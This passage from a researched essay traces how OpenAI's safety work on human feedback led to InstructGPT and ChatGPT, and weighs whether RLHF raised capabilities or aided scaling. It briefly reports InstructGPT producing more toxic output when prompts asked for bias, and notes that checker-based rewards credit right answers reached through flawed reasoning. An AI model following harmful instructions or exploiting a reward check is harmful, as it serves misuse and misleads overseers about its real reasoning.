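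For most of 2022, then, OpenAI's customers seem to have used models trained to imitate good answers, and full RLHF reached them only towards the end of the year. This weakens the claim that OpenAI published the InstructGPT method and sold it unchanged. But the products still depended on human judgments, because labelers' ratings determined which outputs the models learned to imitate. These ratings used the same seven-point scale as those for the InstructGPT paper.

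The two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, have also become evidence in the dispute over RLHF. Christiano considers the difference between them real but modest, and takes this as a sign that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, because the models may differ in their data as well as their training method. OpenAI noted in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time.

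### Who built ChatGPT

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 shortly before ChatGPT, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered both. The two models were closely related, but ChatGPT had begun as a separate project.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who had also worked on InstructGPT, led the creation of ChatGPT. In 2024 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it grew out of WebGPT, the system that answered questions by searching the web. After the first version, the team decided that the next one should hold a conversation, because people usually have follow-up questions and the system sometimes needs to ask what they mean. The team built the new system on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. It could browse the web at first, but the team later put less emphasis on browsing because the model could already answer so many questions without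 it.

Instruction following, rather than chat, was still OpenAI's most important reinforcement learning project, because the company was selling instruction-following models. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the instruction team's methods. The results were unreliable but sometimes amazing, and Schulman recalled that people "forgot about chat for a little while". The researchers later returned to chat and combined the chat and instruction data.

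ChatGPT therefore drew on two earlier strands of work at OpenAI, both of which began with the safety team. The work on following instructions came through InstructGPT, and the work on chat came through WebGPT, which was also trained with human feedback. Ouyang and Wu worked on both WebGPT and the 2020 summarization paper.

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with "the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations.

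To collect rankings, the researchers picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. They ran the cycle of ranking, reward modelling and PPO several times.

A new and much larger group built ChatGPT, but the method had changed less than the people. The group's members had partly inherited that method and partly helped to develop it. OpenAI credited dozens of people for ChatGPT, listing Schulman first. They included ten of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, among them Ouyang, Lowe and Leike, and three of the 2020 paper's nine, but none of the 2019 paper's eight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had left the company by then.

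### What else made ChatGPT different

According to OpenAI's own accounts, ChatGPT had a newer base model than GPT-3, its training data included conversations, and anyone could use it for free on a website. Some critics have therefore been wrong to describe RLHF as more or less the only difference between the two.

GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022. Schulman told Patel that it was good at language and code, and that his team soon found it useful for programming help. Christiano thinks earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. But a strong base model was not enough for popular success. Leike pointed out to Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year before ChatGPT.

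*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), based on interviews with four of the people behind ChatGPT, also gives some idea of what the conversational data added. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said he and his colleagues had not wanted to present ChatGPT as a big advance, because they had only added some conversational data and adjusted the training a little. The conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact".

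Fedus also said that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT. This seems to contradict the paper, where the base model is GPT-3, but he was probably using "InstructGPT" to mean the later instruction models, which OpenAI built on GPT-3.5.

Schulman told Patel that conversations helped because people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. The instruction models' task, completing a text in a helpful way, was vaguely defined, which confused both the models and the people labeling the data. With conversations, people could judge the answers more consistently, and the model developed a more coherent personality and a better sense of what it didn't know. If Schulman is right, dialogue improved the product partly by improving the human feedback, so it is hard to separate their contributions.

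The website may have contributed as much to ChatGPT's popularity as anything in the training. OpenAI made ChatGPT free to use during its "research preview", while the earlier models were mainly for developers. According to Schulman, standard tests showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but ChatGPT was easier to use. Leike told Heaven that the team didn't know why it had spread so fast. Nobody ran an experiment that could settle the question, such as putting text-davinci-002 on a free website with a chat window and counting the users.

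Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider could have made something fairly close if GPT-3.5 had been available there, but not with a single round of training on text written by people. Such text is hard for a model to match, however good the text is. Without reinforcement learning (RL), an outsider would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs, which Schulman said looks "a bit more like RL".

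He also thought that putting a chat window on an instruction model released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close". He didn't name the model, but he said OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which fits text-davinci-003. It was good at writing and poetry, but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limits.

One person made these guesses 18 months after the launch, though he was as well placed as anyone to make them. If he is right, ChatGPT could have used another algorithm in place of PPO, but it needed people to correct the model's outputs repeatedly. The safety team had worked out how to do this on summaries, by repeatedly generating outputs, asking people to judge them and training the model again.

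ChatGPT also inherited some of the method's faults. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the chatbot was often too wordy. It blamed trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and training too hard on a reward model, a problem for which it cited the 2020 summarization paper. The habit of beginning answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" also came from human feedback. Leike told Heaven that nobody had put the phrase in explicitly, but that raters ranked it highly.

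There is therefore strong evidence that the training method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT came from OpenAI's safety research on human feedback. OpenAI named its sources, some of the same researchers carried the method from one project to the next, and the same faults recurred. But the base model's knowledge came from pretraining, and the customer requests, the conversations and the free website came from OpenAI's later product work.

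## Did human feedback make models more capable or only more useful?

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the knowledge or skill, or because it has both but doesn't use them. Training can teach the model a new skill or get it to use one it already has. The second is called elicitation.

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, and InstructGPT began the story. Over 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, so fine-tuning can hardly have taught the model French. GPT-3 had already learned French in pretraining, but it continued the request as if it were one item in a list of writing exercises. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the point, and they noted that InstructGPT often answered in English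 when the instruction was in another language.

The line between capable and useful is harder to draw when a model succeeds only some of the time. When GPT-3 was asked what a list in a short computer program was for, it answered the question in about half of its attempts, but once replied with four multiple-choice options instead. It had the ability in one sense, but few customers could build a product on answers that unreliable.

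Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore let a system do new kinds of work.

### Why the distinction matters for risk

Christiano's defence of his work relies partly on this distinction. He argues that RLHF does not seem to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, and that it affects progress indirectly by making AI systems more useful. He thinks it is unwise to try to slow AI by keeping systems bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public opposes new ones, which might suit someone who wants lower taxes but is a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do to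 society.

His critics reply that usefulness brings in revenue, and that AI companies spend revenue on chips, researchers and larger pretraining runs, which give models new abilities. If so, RLHF could speed up dangerous capabilities without teaching a model anything. The tax comparison also looks different to these critics, because someone who expects a government to spend its revenue on something disastrous has a reason to keep taxes painful.

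Christiano thinks this indirect effect is small. Comparing a model before and after RLHF can show whether the training adds ability directly, but not how much investment a better product attracts.

### What InstructGPT lost

"Alignment tax" is safety researchers' term for the performance lost, or the extra resources needed, when making a model behave as intended. They worry that a high tax would tempt developers to use a more capable but less well-behaved model. Safety teams therefore have a good reason to lower the tax, but doing so also improves the product.

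InstructGPT had such a tax at first. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models. The prompts included a few worked examples wherever the test allowed them.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
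| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest next event) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With PPO alone, the model's scores fell by about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Mixing in updates on pretraining text reversed all of the SQuAD drop and most of the translation drop, and labelers liked the model's answers about as much as before. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered three of the four scores, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the declines.

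The repair was incomplete. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2, only slightly above the 13.1 of the model trained with PPO alone.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the lost scores, and it greatly reduced the model's reward. Training on ordinary text worked better. The recovery suggests that much of the lost ability was still in the model but harder to reach, although the model may have relearned some of it.

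### Larger models and the exam comparison

Anthropic found that RLHF's effect on test performance depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The smaller ones did worse on many tests after RLHF. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better when the prompt contained no worked examples and about the same when it did.

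This pattern suggests that RLHF elicited abilities the large models already had. Worked examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, and RLHF seems to have taught the models this in advance. If RLHF had also given the large models new knowledge or reasoning skill, they should have kept some of their lead once the base models had examples to follow.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave the base model and the model after RLHF the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the law school admission test and three levels of sommelier theory. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that this training did not substantially change the base model's capability.

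Scores changed much more on individual exams than on average. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. It gained about 13 points in chemistry and 12 on a high school mathematics contest, the AMC 12, but lost about 13 in microeconomics and 9 in calculus. Part of this variation may be chance, because some of the exams are short. The gain on the AMC 12 was three more correct answers out of 25, and the loss in microeconomics was four fewer out of 30.

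The way OpenAI ran the exams also made it more likely that RLHF would show almost no effect. Each prompt included worked explanations and answers from a similar exam, which gave the base model much of the guidance that RLHF would otherwise provide. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method for those probably benefits from a model's ability to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore good evidence about knowledge and reasoning under favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure how much RLHF helps someone who simply types a question.

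On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it did much better after RLHF. OpenAI noted that it had not checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test. This improvement could be elicitation too, because a base model may have learned that a saying is false and still complete it the way most web pages do.

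The GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, so when it gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, made these probabilities much less accurate on a set of multiple-choice questions. This made it harder for users to know when to trust the model, even though its exam average stayed the same.

### How much can 1,000 examples do?

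If post-training mostly brings out what a model already knows, a small amount of it should have a large effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%.

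Zhou and colleagues proposed that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them which style and format to use with people. A thousand examples are far too few to teach medicine, history and programming from scratch, so the result supports the elicitation view. It is weaker evidence about RLHF itself, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models and GPT-4 still beat LIMA more often than it lost.

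All these models are now several generations old, and newer work gives reasons to be careful with such comparisons. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared Meta's base models with their instruction-tuned versions on forecasting and found that the effect of post-training depended on model size. The comparison does not show which part of post-training was responsible, because Meta's post-training includes RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on answer format, and the company does not release the intermediate models.

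OpenAI's exam comparison has the same problem, since OpenAI used "RLHF" and "post-training" almost interchangeably. The difference between a base model and a finished chatbot results from everything done in between. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need the model from just before that stage, which companies seldom publish.

Reinforcement learning does not always involve training on human preferences. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them about unchanged. But the experiments were about mathematical problem solving, so they do not show what a reward model fitted to people's preferences would do.

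### Measuring the gain in computing power

Gains in customer satisfaction and exam marks have no common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain as one. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

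To calculate it, take a model that developers trained with an amount of compute C, add the technique, and measure its new performance. Then estimate C′, the compute that an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is

gain = C′ / C

If a technique improves a model's performance on a task as much as five times the training compute would, the gain is 5. A gain of 1 means the technique made no difference.

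Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often calculate only a lower bound on a technique's gain from published results. When a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, the gain must be at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute rose in proportion to size. This comparison alone therefore implies a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 175 / 1.3, or about 135. Davidson and colleagues put the gain for instruction following at more than 3,900. On other language benchmarks, they found a gain of more than 130 on some and none on many.

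By comparison, they estimated that chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to reason step by step, had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5.

The figure of 3,900 is so large partly because pretraining is a very inefficient way to make a model follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that making language models bigger "does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent". If more compute hardly raises a score, matching even a moderate improvement would take an enormous amount of it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that human feedback was worth a 3,900-fold increase in pretraining.

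InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA show how this happens. An automatic grader rated 19% of answers from the smallest GPT-3 in the comparison as both true and informative, and 25% of answers from the largest, which was trained with about 135 times as much compute. The largest InstructGPT reached 69%. At six percentage points per 135-fold increase in compute, no realistic amount of pretraining would have closed the gap.

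The small InstructGPT that labelers preferred to a giant GPT-3 scored lower than it on three other tests. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 24 on DROP against the larger model's 35, 58 on SQuAD against 70, and 28 on translation against 40. It also scored slightly below the GPT-3 of its own size on all three, so its compute-equivalent gain on these tests was below 1. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that RLHF improved helpfulness to users more than a hundredfold increase in size did, on the kinds of tasks their customers brought.

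Davidson and colleagues warned against treating a gain on one benchmark as a measure of overall improvement. More pretraining tends to improve many skills at once, whereas techniques applied afterwards often improve only a few. Instruction following doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it is a single skill but people rely on it to use nearly all of a model's other skills.

Their work also gives a reason to doubt that elicitation matters little for risk. They noted that people can improve a model after its release, often for less than 1% of its training cost, and recommended that safety evaluators leave a margin for abilities that later techniques might bring out. Better elicitation makes a model more useful to criminals as well as to honest customers. But if many actors can bring out an ability cheaply, holding back one technique may only delay its discovery. Christiano similarly argues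 that without RLHF, people would underestimate what AI systems can do and then face a more abrupt change when they found out.

### What did RLHF add to supervised fine-tuning?

Comparing RLHF models with base models can overstate RLHF's importance, because developers could have used supervised fine-tuning alone, which Christiano thinks works nearly as well. Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but an overall preference does not show what RLHF improved.

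RLHF could help most with avoiding bad answers. Supervised training gives a model only answers to copy, whereas RLHF also gives low scores to the model's own bad answers. One participant in the forum debate with Christiano guessed that the two methods differ only modestly in the quality of their good answers, and more in how well they prevent bad ones. If companies decide whether to release a chatbot mainly by its worst behaviour, RLHF could be worth more commercially than a modest difference in average quality suggests.

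The InstructGPT results on truthfulness fit this idea. On the TruthfulQA questions, the automatic grader rated 27% of the largest supervised model's answers both true and informative, barely more than GPT-3's, compared with 75% for the model trained with PPO alone. The supervised model avoided falsehoods more often than GPT-3, but many of its true answers were uninformative. Human graders found a smaller benefit from PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues called "small but significant", so the 75% figure probably exaggerates the benefit.

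On toxic language, by contrast, the supervised model did best of the three 175-billion-parameter models that people rated. But its answers also continued the prompts least well, and labelers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many were very short or broken, and a model can score well on toxicity by writing almost nothing.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about as toxic when the prompt didn't. When the prompt asked for biased output, InstructGPT was much more toxic, with an average toxicity score of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the supervised model. Labelers had put helpfulness first during training, so the model also became better at following harmful instructions. This increased its dangerous capability for users who wanted harmful output.

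Developers can apply RLHF to safety more directly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested supervised models and RLHF models for harmlessness, with GPT-4 judging their responses against ChatGPT's. In English, the supervised model lost to ChatGPT in 45% of comparisons and the RLHF model in 24%. In Chinese, losses fell from 37% to 29%. These are sizeable improvements, but the judge was another language model with its own biases, and the test covered only harmlessness.

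RLHF with poor data can also make a model worse. *FLASK* (2023) compared Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot fine-tuned on example conversations, with StableVicuna-13B, a version further trained with RLHF. StableVicuna was better at logical thinking but worse at the other skills tested. The researchers suspected that the RLHF data was of lower quality than Vicuna's training conversations. They left a closer analysis for later, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithms from the effect of the data.

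In short comparisons on ordinary requests, training a model to imitate carefully chosen examples could come close to RLHF, as LIMA did. The evidence that RLHF has a larger advantage is strongest where a model has to avoid a particular kind of mistake. Critics also cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of early 2023 as proof that imitation was not enough, but outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it.

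### Two tests for safety research

Christiano's critics want a way to tell in advance whether a safety project will mostly advance capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a rule that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities. Under this rule, a project that makes models safer only by making them better at everything does not qualify, because ordinary AI research would have brought the same benefit.

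RLHF does well on this test if general capability means exam performance. It raised GPT-4's average exam score by only 0.3 points but greatly improved its truthfulness. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The 82% figure is weaker evidence for RLHF because the two systems had different base models and OpenAI had added other safety measures.

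But Hendrycks and Mazeika counted helpfulness and the ability to carry out clear instructions as general capabilities. By that definition, at least the main result of InstructGPT fails the test, because labelers who preferred a small InstructGPT model to a large GPT-3 were choosing the more helpful model. Only gains in areas such as truthfulness, harmlessness and refusing dangerous requests could count as safety improvements, and InstructGPT's results in those areas were mixed.

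A second test uses benchmark scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' scores on standard capability benchmarks into one general score for each model. They then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. If scores on a safety benchmark rise almost automatically as models become more capable, a better result on it is poor evidence of progress in safety. The title refers to presenting such capability gains as safety gains.

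Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capabilities. These benchmarks included tests of how well chatbots satisfy people's preferences, which are the natural way to measure how well RLHF works. A laboratory that reports a higher preference score as progress in alignment could have got much of the same increase by using a stronger base model.

This correlation could arise because leading companies have both the best base models and the best post-training, so it does not show that RLHF itself raises general capability. InstructGPT is a counterexample, because its preference ratings rose sharply while its scores on several academic tests stayed level or fell.

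Calibration is a better candidate for a safety property separate from capability. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration error had little to do with general capability, so larger models would not automatically be better calibrated. Post-training also made GPT-4's calibration worse.

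## Did the safety team's plans help drive the scaling of language models?

Research on human feedback may have sped up AI by encouraging OpenAI to build larger language models, as well as by improving products. A model can learn from people's judgments only if it already understands language fairly well, and in 2017 no language model did. Safety researchers who wanted to test their ideas on language therefore had a reason to want bigger models. If this led OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 sooner, or to make them larger, the safety team helped accelerate pretraining.

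### What Anthropic's founders said

In December 2024, Anthropic published a filmed conversation among its co-founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-2 or GPT-3 at OpenAI. One of them recalled an old worry that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with people. Language models appealed to the group because they would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

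Amodei then called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", explaining that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

This fits Christiano's account of the unpromising prototype he and Radford built in 2017. It also fits what Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in a 2019 interview, which she quotes in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI: "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He wanted the model to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

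The 2019 quotation is better evidence than the 2024 one. By 2024, Amodei ran a company known for its concern with safety, so he had an interest in describing his earlier work as safety research. In 2019 that company did not exist, and nobody was yet accusing him of having started a race.

Neither statement shows that feedback was the only motive, and "the whole reason" is hard to reconcile with Amodei's other interviews. In August 2023 he gave Patel a much longer account in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, saying he had gradually come to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, beginning with speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu. When he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, the results improved in a very regular way.

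Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn", and Amodei took this to mean that the pattern went beyond speech. He later saw it in robotics and in the video game Dota. Radford's work on GPT-1 convinced him that it also held for language. GPT-1 learned to predict text and could then do other tasks after a little extra training. Amodei's answer did not mention human feedback.

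However, Patel had asked how Amodei came to believe that scaling would work, not why he wanted to do it. A researcher can be sure that a larger model would be better and still need a reason to spend the money. Amodei came closer to addressing his reasons for scaling when he told Fortune (2023) why he had left OpenAI. He said his group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that they would also need alignment, because computing power doesn't determine a model's values. He presented these as separate beliefs and did not describe scaling as a means to alignment.

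The safety researchers still needed larger models after RLHF began to work. Amodei told Patel that the quality of the models had held back early attempts at debate, because two models must argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He later thought he had been off by a factor of about 100.

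### Forecasting as safety work

Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a second motive in the same conversation. He said the safety team that Amodei started at OpenAI had included the research on scaling because "we thought that forecasting AI trends was important". The team hoped that good forecasts would persuade others to take the team and the problem of safety seriously. Irving's April 2019 slides support this account, since they put Foresight, the group that studied scaling, on the safety side of the company.

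The best-known result of this research was a set of "scaling laws", which Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published in January 2020. The laws relate a language model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used in training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

Amodei gave a simplified example in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview, in which the loss falls by 0.1 units each time the model doubles in size. Making a model 100 times as large takes between six and seven doublings, so its loss should fall by about 0.66 units. (In the published laws, each doubling cuts the loss by a roughly constant percentage instead of a constant amount.) Researchers can therefore train a few small, cheap models and estimate how well a very expensive one would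 predict text.

Such a forecast can serve as a warning that powerful AI may come sooner than people expect. It also helps anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model, because it lowers the risk of wasting the money. Critics in the AI safety community object that OpenAI drew competitors' attention to the rewards of scaling by publishing the laws. They argue that researchers who wanted more time for safety work should have kept the findings private.

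The laws were less useful for predicting what a larger model could do. In Amodei's example, a model with 5 billion parameters always fails to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets 70% or 80% of the sums right. The loss falls smoothly between the two. The safety team could not have used the forecasts to work out how large a model it needed for debate, and Christiano's error over Curie shows how far off a guess could be.

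### The same people on both projects

The lists of authors show how closely OpenAI's work on human feedback and its work on larger models were connected.

| Researcher | Feedback, 2017 (games and robots) | GPT-2, 2019 | Feedback, 2019 (GPT-2) | GPT-3, 2020 | Feedback, 2020 (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alec Radford | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
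| Jeff Wu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daniel Ziegler | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Amodei co-wrote all five papers. Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, had worked on human feedback since 2017. But Christiano and Irving, who led the work on feedback for language models, did not co-write either GPT paper, and Sutskever did not co-write any of the feedback papers.

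The two projects shared an author, but that does not show which one drove the other. Radford was already building language models when he helped Christiano with the 2017 prototype, so his name on the feedback papers is not evidence that he scaled models for the sake of safety.

The two projects may also have shared tools. If the researchers who trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 used the infrastructure that Irving's team had built for its feedback experiments, the safety team's engineering work contributed to scaling. Christiano doesn't say whether they did, and the two teams may have built similar tools separately.

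Hao reports that Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI on the benefits of larger language models. In her account, GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into them, so the memo may have made DeepMind more receptive to the idea without changing much by itself.

The sizes of the models are a useful check on Amodei's statement. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. That September, OpenAI described feedback experiments on a version about half as large. Its 2020 summarization project used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, about one twenty-sixth the size of GPT-3. OpenAI did not report human feedback training on models with 175 billion parameters until 2021, in a project on summarizing whole books and in WebGPT.

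The need for a model that could learn from feedback therefore explains well why OpenAI would build something like GPT-2, but it doesn't explain well why GPT-3 was so large. The 2021 projects show that the feedback researchers had a use for the largest models, and cost may have kept them from using those models sooner, but they could make progress without waiting for GPT-3.

### Who else wanted larger models

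Hao's account of GPT-2 partly supports Amodei. GPT-1 had shown that Radford's approach worked, so OpenAI gave him more computing power to scale it up. This suited Amodei, who was looking for a better setting for human feedback than simulated robots, and the two worked together. Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. Radford would probably have continued without them, but with less help and perhaps less computing power.

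The motives for GPT-3 were different. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately, so that the company would have a lead over less careful developers and could use the time to make its models safe. This was a safety argument, but it depended on beliefs about competitors and would have applied just as well if nobody had invented RLHF.

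Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen chips. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once to train a single model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued that scaling up more gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

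The company's other leaders took his side for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling the transformer, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt the biggest thing possible. IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an article about Hao's book, describes Brockman as the engineer who focused on making the scaling happen.

OpenAI also had to persuade Bill Gates, who was sceptical about Microsoft's planned investment and had little interest in Dota or robotic hands. He wanted a model that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. In April 2019, a group of OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2, and Hao writes that this swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to build larger language models before it had published any results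 from using human feedback on language.

Christiano recalls another safety argument for scaling that was unrelated to RLHF and common at OpenAI in its early days. If AI developers moved slowly while chips kept improving, someone could later use all the spare computing power at once and cause a sudden, disruptive jump. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. On this view, building larger models early makes progress more gradual and gives society more time to adjust.

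In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei compared large models to a computer cluster, infrastructure that safety researchers need before they can start on the problems they care about. But he said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than those of other organisations, and that it was enough to work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense language model (one that uses all its parameters for every piece of text). By the standard Amodei set in 2022, safety research did not need such a large increase.

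### Would OpenAI have scaled anyway?

The evidence suggests that OpenAI scaled its language models partly in order to use human feedback, but it does not show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept them small. Whether the safety team's plans made a difference depends on which part of this history one imagines removing.

Even if nobody at OpenAI had planned to train language models on human feedback, Radford would still have had his GPT-1 results, and Sutskever and Amodei would still have believed in scaling. Altman and Brockman would still have wanted an impressive model, and Amodei would still have wanted a lead over competitors. GPT-2 might have come somewhat later or been somewhat smaller, but there is little reason to think GPT-3 would have been very different.

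If people worried about AI safety had refused to help build language models at all, it would have mattered much more, because OpenAI would have lost Amodei, Brown and several of their colleagues. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, a project that cost tens of millions of dollars. He had also pushed for the largest possible increase in scale when others wanted a smaller one. Sutskever, Altman and Brockman might have built a model of the same size without him, but they would have had to find someone else to lead the work and persuade the doubters.

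Christiano similarly thinks the strongest argument that the safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff". He said he disagreed with these critics about nearly every point, including this one, but found this disagreement more interesting than the others.

His estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days includes his work on RLHF and his part in early language model training, but not the work of Amodei, Brown and the rest of the GPT-3 team.

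## Do reasoning models descend from the same method?

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the national mathematical olympiad. OpenAI credited these results to large-scale reinforcement learning. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that OpenAI later increased the computing power for this training by another order of magnitude, and that performance kept improving.

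RLHF raised GPT-4's average exam score by only 0.3 points. If the same research also led to reasoning models, it advanced capabilities much more than that.

### Rewards from a checker

The new training uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check instead of a model of human preference. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the checker as a program that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training goes through a cycle:

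1. Developers collect problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several solutions to each problem, including its working.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

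Nobody grades the reasoning steps, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake still earns the full reward. The method also needs problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

DeepSeek published the best-documented example in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models: R1-Zero, which learned from automatic checks alone, and R1, which went through several further stages. The table compares R1-Zero with InstructGPT.

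| Part | InstructGPT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A base model after supervised fine-tuning | A base model |
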